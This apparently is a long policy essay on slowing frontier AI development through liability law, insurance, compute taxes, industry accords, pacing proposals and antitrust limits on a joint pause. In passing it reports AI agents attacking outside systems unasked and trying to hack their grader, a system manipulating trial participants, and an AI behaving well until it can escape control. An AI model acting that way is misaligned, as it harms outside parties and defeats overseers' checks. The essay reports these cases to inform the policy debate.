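Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor who advises legislators on AI, argues for strict liability. Under negligence law, when a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court would likewise ask whether a developer had done the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. Negligence law can therefore improve precautions without changing the pace of development. Under strict liability, which already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful, so it would also have a reason to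 wait if waiting made harm less likely.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, makes the opposing case. A developer collects only part of the benefit its model creates, so charging it for all the harm can stop it from releasing a useful model. Suppose a model creates $100 billion in benefits, of which the developer collects $20 billion, and causes $30 billion in harm. Society gains $70 billion, but under strict liability the developer loses $10 billion, so it doesn't release the model. A court applying negligence can take the wider benefits into account. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a freely released model that finds software flaws and could help defenders more than attackers.

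Weil answers that if a product is worth its risks, customers will pay a price that covers the liability. This holds when the people who benefit are paying customers, but not when they get the model free or benefit from someone else's use of it. Strict liability gives developers a better reason to slow down, but it also keeps some useful models from being released.

### Harm larger than the company

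Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. A million deaths would do that much damage if each were valued at $10 million, somewhat below the figure US regulators use. Society's expected loss is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. Society should want a $50 billion precaution that would remove the danger, but the company would refuse it unless it had at least $5 trillion to lose.

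Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled how such defendants behave. The best level of care, x, minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the loss. A party with assets y smaller than ℓ acts as if the loss were only y, so under strict liability it takes too little care, and none at all if y is small enough. It also takes up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

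This problem is smaller under a negligence rule. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster in the example. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $8.75 billion in expected payments, so the company would not take it. Under negligence, the company would avoid the full $17.5 billion in expected payments if courts accepted the precaution as reasonable care, so it would take it. This gives courts a reason to prefer negligence for very large harms, if they can tell which precautions are reasonable. Weil doubts that they can for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful models safe.

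If a catastrophe would ruin the company, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it more careful. In the two-lab example, a catastrophe destroys the prize, so a lab could pay damages only from its other assets. Liability would make it careful only if those assets were worth more than 146, almost one and a half times the whole prize. Google, with its other businesses, is better able to pay than OpenAI or Anthropic.

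A huge debt to victims can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer awaiting a judgment it cannot pay may "gamble for resurrection". Racing ahead might earn enough to save it, and any further harm would cost it nothing because it already faces bankruptcy.

These problems are worst for the largest harms. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The most valuable developers could pay that much, but a smaller one might not be able to pay even $1 billion.

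### Damages for near misses

Weil's main fix is to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that would deceive people might have done something far worse.

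The company in the example could pay only $1.75 trillion of the $10 trillion, so payments for near misses would have to cover the other $8.25 trillion. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, each should cost the company an extra $82.5 billion. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company would expect one near miss, so it would expect to pay $82.5 billion for near misses and $17.5 billion for the catastrophe itself. The total equals the $100 billion society expects to lose, so the company would now buy the $50 billion precaution.

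If there are only two near misses for every catastrophe, the extra charge for each near miss is about $4.1 trillion, more than the company has. Even at $1 million a life, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of over $8,000 trillion, which this company could cover through such charges only if there were more than 4,500 near misses for every extinction. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. They may well be rare for the danger that worries Weil most, since an AI system trying to escape human control might behave well until it could succeed.

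Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Readers raised this objection to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's 2024 summary of the proposal. Weil replied that courts should award the extra damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. Judges would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen and how much a precaution would have reduced that chance.

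Existing US law is another obstacle. According to Weil, courts can award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that did not occur. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $500 million, but the example calls for $82.5 billion. Weil thinks new legislation is the more likely route.

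Ramakrishnan worries more generally that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and reporting them. Damages for near misses could make this worse, because reporting one would provide evidence for a very large claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose, but concludes that the law must also require investigation before any harm occurs.

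### Insurance and shared liability

Shavell also studied compulsory insurance. A fair premium for covering the full $10 trillion would be $100 billion, of which $82.5 billion would cover losses the company could not pay itself. The company would not buy such a policy voluntarily. But if the law required one, and the insurer waived the premium for a company that removed the danger, spending $50 billion on the precaution would save the company $100 billion in premiums.

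Insurance encourages precautions only if the insurer can see which ones a company takes. If it can't, a fully insured company has no reason to take any, and may be less careful than one that risks losing its own assets. An AI insurer could check who has access to a model or how well a test system is sealed off from the internet. It would have more trouble judging whether the model was hiding its aims.

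Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that insurers would judge developers more strictly than auditors chosen and paid by the developers, because a lenient insurer has to pay for the accidents, whereas an auditor can keep its client by being lenient. Insurers can also start without a record of past losses by charging more for risks they don't understand, as they did with satellites.

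The argument works for harms that insurers can pay for. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but expects some protection because precautions against ordinary accidents, such as containing models better during tests, also make catastrophes less likely. However, insurers have no financial reason to demand a long delay to prevent a disaster they would never pay for.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would duplicate insurance that people already have. They would pay for the duplicate cover through higher insurance costs, and could end up worse off even if AI became somewhat safer. This objection is more persuasive for everyday injuries than for catastrophes that no existing policy covers.

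Nuclear power offers a precedent for sharing larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has since amended, US reactor operators carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator pays a share of the excess. Weil proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which the leading developers would share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused.

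Suppose three developers, each worth $1.75 trillion, share liability for the $10 trillion disaster. Together they could pay $5.25 trillion. The one that creates the danger would still lose only its own $1.75 trillion, so it would still refuse to spend $50 billion on the precaution. Its refusal would cost the other two an expected $35 billion between them. The precaution would cut the three developers' combined expected losses by $52.5 billion, slightly more than it costs, but a developer that paid for it alone would be $32.5 billion worse off on average. The other two would therefore have to inspect its work and either compel it to act or help to pay. US reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they were not racing one another to develop a new product.

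Price-Anderson also caps what the industry must pay, at roughly $16 billion an accident. For some AI catastrophes, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict liability that is capped and falls only on the developer. A cap helps insurers offer cover because they know the most they could have to pay. But a cap of $100 billion would cut the example company's expected loss from $17.5 billion to $1 billion. Weil therefore rejects a cap for AI, arguing that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the nuclear industry, detailed safety rules did much to prevent accidents.

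### Taxing or subsidising computing power

A tax avoids the problem of bankrupt defendants because the developer pays before any disaster. In the original two-lab example, a tax of 21 on going fast would make care the better choice for each lab, whatever its rival did. The tax could also cancel the gains from business stealing. However, the government would have to recognise dangerous haste and put a price on it, a judgement that liability was meant to leave to developers.

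Governments could more easily tax computing power, which they can measure. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied whether making it dearer or cheaper would make developers safer. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its performance, p, and its odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

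p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Above that threshold, scaling up both kinds of compute together makes a system more dangerous. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling all compute lowers a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%, so a compute tax helps. If θ is 0.5, doubling all compute raises those odds by about 19%, so the same tax makes disaster more likely. The paper does not estimate θ for advanced AI, so its results don't show which effect a real tax would have.

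Jensen and colleagues then consider what happens when a government or cloud provider offers one developer cheaper compute. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A modest discount can increase the risk by making rivals cut safety to keep up. If higher performance makes safety much harder, it is usually better to give the discount to the more productive developer, since helping the weaker one narrows the gap between them and intensifies the race. In some cases, giving no discount is safest.

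Favouring the more cautious developer is not reliably safer either. It helps if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two differ only slightly, or if the cautious one just fears a disaster more, helping the less cautious one can be better, because it then has less need to cut corners and its cautious rival won't cut many to catch up.

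These results come from computer calculations at selected values, not from general proofs, and the developers in the model cannot leave the race. Unlike a subsidy for safety research alone, the discounts apply to all compute, so a developer can use the savings to improve performance. Weil favours subsidies for safety research even alongside liability, because a developer that discovers a safety method gets only a small part of the benefit when everyone else can use it.

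### The law in 2026

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on the general law of negligence and defective products, which state courts are now applying to chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives online platforms for what their users post. Stan also reports that the chatbot company Character.AI settled claims against it and that Florida sued OpenAI.

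Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states accuse the company of advertising its products as safe while those products encouraged violence, suicide and delusions. The complaints also cover the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of such agents. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had persuaded the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*).

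In an earlier suit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to release a model a day before Google's. Ramakrishnan, who wants courts to ease the burden of proof when a model clearly malfunctions, cites the suit as evidence that injured people would still look for specific proof of negligence. These allegations are unproven, and the people making them stand to gain money or political credit if they win. If courts accept such claims, negligence law could punish a developer for rushing its tests, but not for releasing a model quickly after reasonable testing.

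The European Union has gone further towards strict liability for ordinary harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and injured them, but not that the maker was careless, and courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof too difficult. The directive covers death, injury, psychological harm and damage to private property, but businesses cannot use it to claim their losses. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

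### What lawsuits cannot reach

Liability works best when victims can trace an injury to a particular system and its developer can afford to pay. Suicides that a chatbot encouraged, break-ins by AI agents and bad medical advice can all meet those conditions, although proving the cause may be hard. Liability fails in the case of human extinction because no one would be left to bring a claim. Weil adds that nobody could bring an ordinary injury claim over election interference or the spread of false information, since the harm falls on society at large.

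Courts may also be too slow, because judges, unlike legislatures, have to wait for a case before they can set rules. Fifteen months after the Raines sued, families in San Francisco still did not know whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible. In Gan's main scenario, the whole takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Not everyone who contributes to the harm from racing can be held liable for it. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes enough about its models for others to catch up, which frightens the leading labs into releasing products carelessly. People hurt by one of those products could sue the lab that released it, but not the developer that set off the rush.

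Even labs that paid for every injury could still race. Suppose a catastrophe in the two-lab example costs outsiders 100 instead of 1,000, and the labs can pay in full under the same rules. Against a careful rival, a lab expects 48 from being careful and 53 from going fast. Against a fast rival, it expects 17 from being careful and 25 from going fast. Both labs therefore go fast and expect 25 each, although each would expect 48 if both were careful. They pay for all the harm to outsiders but not for the business they take from each other, because courts do not award damages to a company just because its rival reached the market first.

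## The case for rules that bind every developer

Liability still lets a developer gain by reaching the market first. A limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every developer removes that gain, because no lab can then win customers from a more careful one by going faster.

In the original two-lab example, both labs would rather both be careful than both race, so each would support a law against racing, even though each would break a voluntary promise to hold back. A developer can sincerely ask for regulation while still racing, because only an outside body can change what its rival does.

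The law needs a penalty, which must be larger the less often the regulator catches a breach. A lab gains at most 20.5 by going fast, so a fine of 21, like the tax discussed earlier, is enough if the regulator catches every breach. If it catches half, the fine must exceed 41, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 205, more than twice the prize. A regulator that sees little of what happens inside a lab therefore can't rely on fines.

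A weaker rule can be enough in the more dangerous version of the example, where each lab prefers to be careful if the other is. Going fast gains a lab nothing against a careful rival and only 6.5 against a fast one, so an expected fine of 7 makes care the better choice whatever its rival does. Even a poorly enforced rule might work if it convinced each lab that the other would obey.

A government can also require more safety than the labs would agree to between themselves. Two careful labs would refuse to pay 5 to remove the last 2% of risk, even though society as a whole would gain 22, but a law could make them pay. However, if a regulator misjudges how fast it is safe to go, its mistake binds every company. When only one company makes that mistake, another can show that it was wrong.

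### From a staff letter to a signed accord

The idea gained support inside the industry during 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of creating better AI. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Signers who owned shares in their employers had some financial reason not to sign.

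The White House already had a framework for reviewing the most advanced models, under an executive order of June 2, but it was voluntary and confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for AI regulation. On September 9, its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework.

Three days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for changing pace. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet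 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
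- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some of this coordination would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify compliance.

He ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

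Microsoft's Satya Nadella joined the heads of the rival labs in supporting the plan, according to Parekh (2026) in the industry newsletter *AI*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train their models on, disagreed. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to do the same. He also said that OpenAI would welcome federal standards but did not need to wait for a law to work on safety. A company can do some safety work alone, but acting alone will not bring about a slowdown that each company would accept only if the others did too.

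On September 29, leaders of six companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A developer should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and a separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then test the controls, and an independent board committee should read the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

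The voluntary White House AI safety accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Deutscher adds that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. A common rule rests instead on the idea that each company's safe pace depends on what the others do. Gan's calculations suggest that audits of this kind would reduce the danger but leave the incentive to race.

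The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text includes a statement that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the pact "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### A leaked bill, a declaration and an outline

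On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would have let evaluators work without a licence and required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before it could block a model. It would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

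On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement gave no assurance about Google's pace to a developer that wanted it before slowing its own.

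Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 with an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with power to block both their release and further training inside the company.
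- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above set levels of capability, a developer could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei rejected a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from negligence claims.

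The outline is much stricter than the bill leaked six weeks earlier. It would license outside testers, let somebody stop a model without first proving that catastrophe is imminent, and leave most state laws in place. Criticism may have changed the company's position, or the bill may have been designed to pass Congress. A bill shows what a company will settle for, so the gap is a reason to judge Anthropic by the text it lobbies for next.

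### The laws so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of two sets of binding rules that already cover the leading developers. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

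The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but its authority over models that developers keep for their own research is less clear.

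The most restrictive proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise existing models (2026, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*). Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

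| Measure | Who is bound | Limit on speed | Who checks | Penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | None | Internal teams, outside auditors, board committees | None | Signed, voluntary |
| Paris Call | Ten companies, six countries | None | Outside testers "where appropriate" | None | Signed, voluntary |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None | California officials, from company reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
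| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | None, but officials can restrict a model | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Frontier developers | Only if a court finds imminent catastrophic risk | Unlicensed evaluators | A court can block the model | No, draft |
| Amodei's outline | Companies at or near the frontier | Waiting period and capability thresholds | Government or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Testers can block release or training | No, outline |
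| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Anyone building the listed systems | Ban and pause | New federal department | Criminal, in Reason's reading | No, introduced |

Neither law in force sets a pace for development, and their fines are small compared with the value of a lead. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European fine, 3% of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion at that rate. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month head start raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.5%, before counting the added danger. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that is about $44 billion. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the head start is worth more than the European fine. The power to withdraw a model from sale threatens a developer much more than either fine.

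### Capping research computing

A limit on the pace of AI development has to restrict something inspectors can measure, and developers can then look for ways to make progress that the measurement doesn't capture.

One option is to cap the computing power used for capability research, as Gan's common rule does. Inspectors can estimate a company's total computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they would find it much harder to see how the company divides that power among different uses. A developer could describe an experiment as safety work, or generate training data on machines that it reports as serving customers. If its researchers use an AI model to write code for the next one, the developer could call that ordinary office use.

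It also matters whether the cap is a share of a lab's compute or an absolute amount. In Gan's scenario each lab's total compute doubles every six months, so a lab limited to using a quarter of its compute for research could, after six months, use an amount equal to half its original total. An absolute cap prevents this, but it doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. If better algorithms doubled what researchers could do with each chip every eight months, a cap that halved research compute would lose its effect after eight months unless the government tightened it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who raises this objection to limits based on computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

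### Waiting before AI helps to build AI

Amodei suggests a legal waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days between finishing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve the next one. To check compliance, an inspector would need to know when training ended, how capable the model is, and what the company's staff and automated systems use it for.

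The delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research m times as fast, a wait of w days sets the lab back by w(1 − 1/m) days. A 90-day wait therefore sets it back 45 days if the new model would double the pace of research, about 8 days if it would raise the pace by a tenth, and 81 days if it would make research ten times as fast. The rule has the most effect when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most necessary.

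Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For those 14 days, it will not use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, finds the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless" (Häggström, 2026, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, or half that if each model doubles the pace of research.

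Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company could comply on paper by releasing many small improvements, so that no single model counts as significantly more capable, or by keeping a model officially in training while its researchers use unfinished versions. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a technique for finding a model's mistakes can also make the next model better. Unless the rule also covered other companies' models, a lab could wait out the period on its own system while using a rival's newest one.

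### Making the case before training

The last design would require developers to present a safety case before training a stronger model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. Such a limit has to specify which models need a safety case and what the case has to show.

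Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22 that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they can monitor AI well enough, for instance with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He would judge capability partly by a model's perplexity, or how well it predicts text it has not seen, as measured before the later stages of its training (KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026)).

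A model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability p to each one that comes next. The score OpenAI publishes is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to that score, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity close to 2, though he does not know what they will be.

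Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first scores 0.76 per token, the second scores 0.58, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.68. An unadjusted limit would therefore bind Anthropic before OpenAI. Scoring per character would solve this problem, but the labs would also need to test their models on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it. At present each lab measures its models on its own private code.

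Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a deeper problem on December 4. A lab could stop just short of the agreed limit and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning, which improves a model that has already learned to predict text by rewarding it for successful answers. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction score, about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic has a stake in resisting a measure that its competitor designed, but the difference between the two OpenAI models supports the objection. Pachocki's proposal does allow for "other measurements" alongside perplexity.

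Even with a reliable threshold, a developer writing a safety case before training has to predict how a model that does not exist yet will behave. The developer also knows much more than the official who reads the case. It could split one large training run into several that each fall below the threshold, or present a new model as an update to an approved one. Regulators would need authority to reopen an approved case as training proceeds.

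Rivals need proof that a developer's voluntary slowdown is real. Altman and Brockman wrote on November 30 that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". According to The Rupture Brief, their essay named no outside verifier. Rivals deciding whether to slow down too would have had only OpenAI's word that it had paused.

### Opposition from the White House

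The Trump administration objects to most of these measures in principle. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the president with removing "overreaching and harmful AI policies" and with opposing the costs that varying state laws impose on companies. The administration's proposed national framework would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies. When Trump signed the accord, he said AI companies should police themselves, and Sacks later dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

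The complaint about varying state laws has some force, since a developer that sells the same model everywhere may have to file different reports in different states, but it supports a single national standard rather than no standard. The case for self-policing is also weaker when the problem is speed. A company can inspect its own controls, as the accord asks, but it cannot control how fast its rivals move, and it may lose customers if it slows down.

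The White House also has a political reason to prefer a voluntary pact and accept a signed promise as enough. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. That motive does not make the administration's fear of falling behind China unreasonable.

Even people who support legislation have a practical reason to worry about delay. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a bill can easily spend 18 months in Congress, which is as long as Gan's whole takeoff period. A law that let a regulator adjust the limits would help, though it would also leave more to officials' judgement.

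### Complaints that the drafts are too weak

Safety advocates want binding rules but distrust the companies' versions. They called Anthropic's leaked bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are "still woefully inadequate". Other campaigners have stopped looking to the industry for proposals. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that a new public movement called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

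The leaked bill's most consequential weakness was its burden of proof. Suppose experts put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe over the next two years at 10%. Almost any weighing of harms and benefits would justify delaying the model, but a judge might well decide that the danger wasn't imminent, and the developer could proceed. If the developer had to show that the model was safe, the same uncertainty would be enough to hold it back. Mistakes under the bill's rule would harm the public, while mistakes under the alternative would harm developers and the people who would have used the model.

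A modest law can still be worth passing if it puts inspectors inside the labs, because they could supply the evidence for a stricter limit later. That argument fails if the law cancels stronger state rules. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of those rules, and the administration's framework would override more. Amodei's November outline would let states keep most of theirs.

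## The case against slowing down together

While Congress debates rules for every developer, the developers could agree among themselves to slow down. Six days after Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok filed a class action in California to stop a joint slowdown. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the consumers' argument that slowing down together would make paid subscriptions worth less. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which protects competition.

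Other opponents of a joint slowdown say that rules drafted with the leading companies will protect those companies, or that delay will keep a beneficial technology from people who need it.

In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) writes that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this shows that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

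The executives' public praise for a proposal is weak evidence of a deal, since none of them named a speed or a date. The weeks of private talks could be stronger evidence if they covered the pace of development, but they may have covered only safety methods. The plaintiffs also have a financial stake, because they are asking for triple damages.

### How antitrust law treats a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm it does. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se" and refuse to hear any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

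A coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could therefore condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, wants the law to make room for safety work.

The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops work on any that fail. Other developers then stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares the legal risk of four versions of this scheme.

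| Version | What makes a lab pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Uncertain, because one lab's failed test still stops its rivals |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

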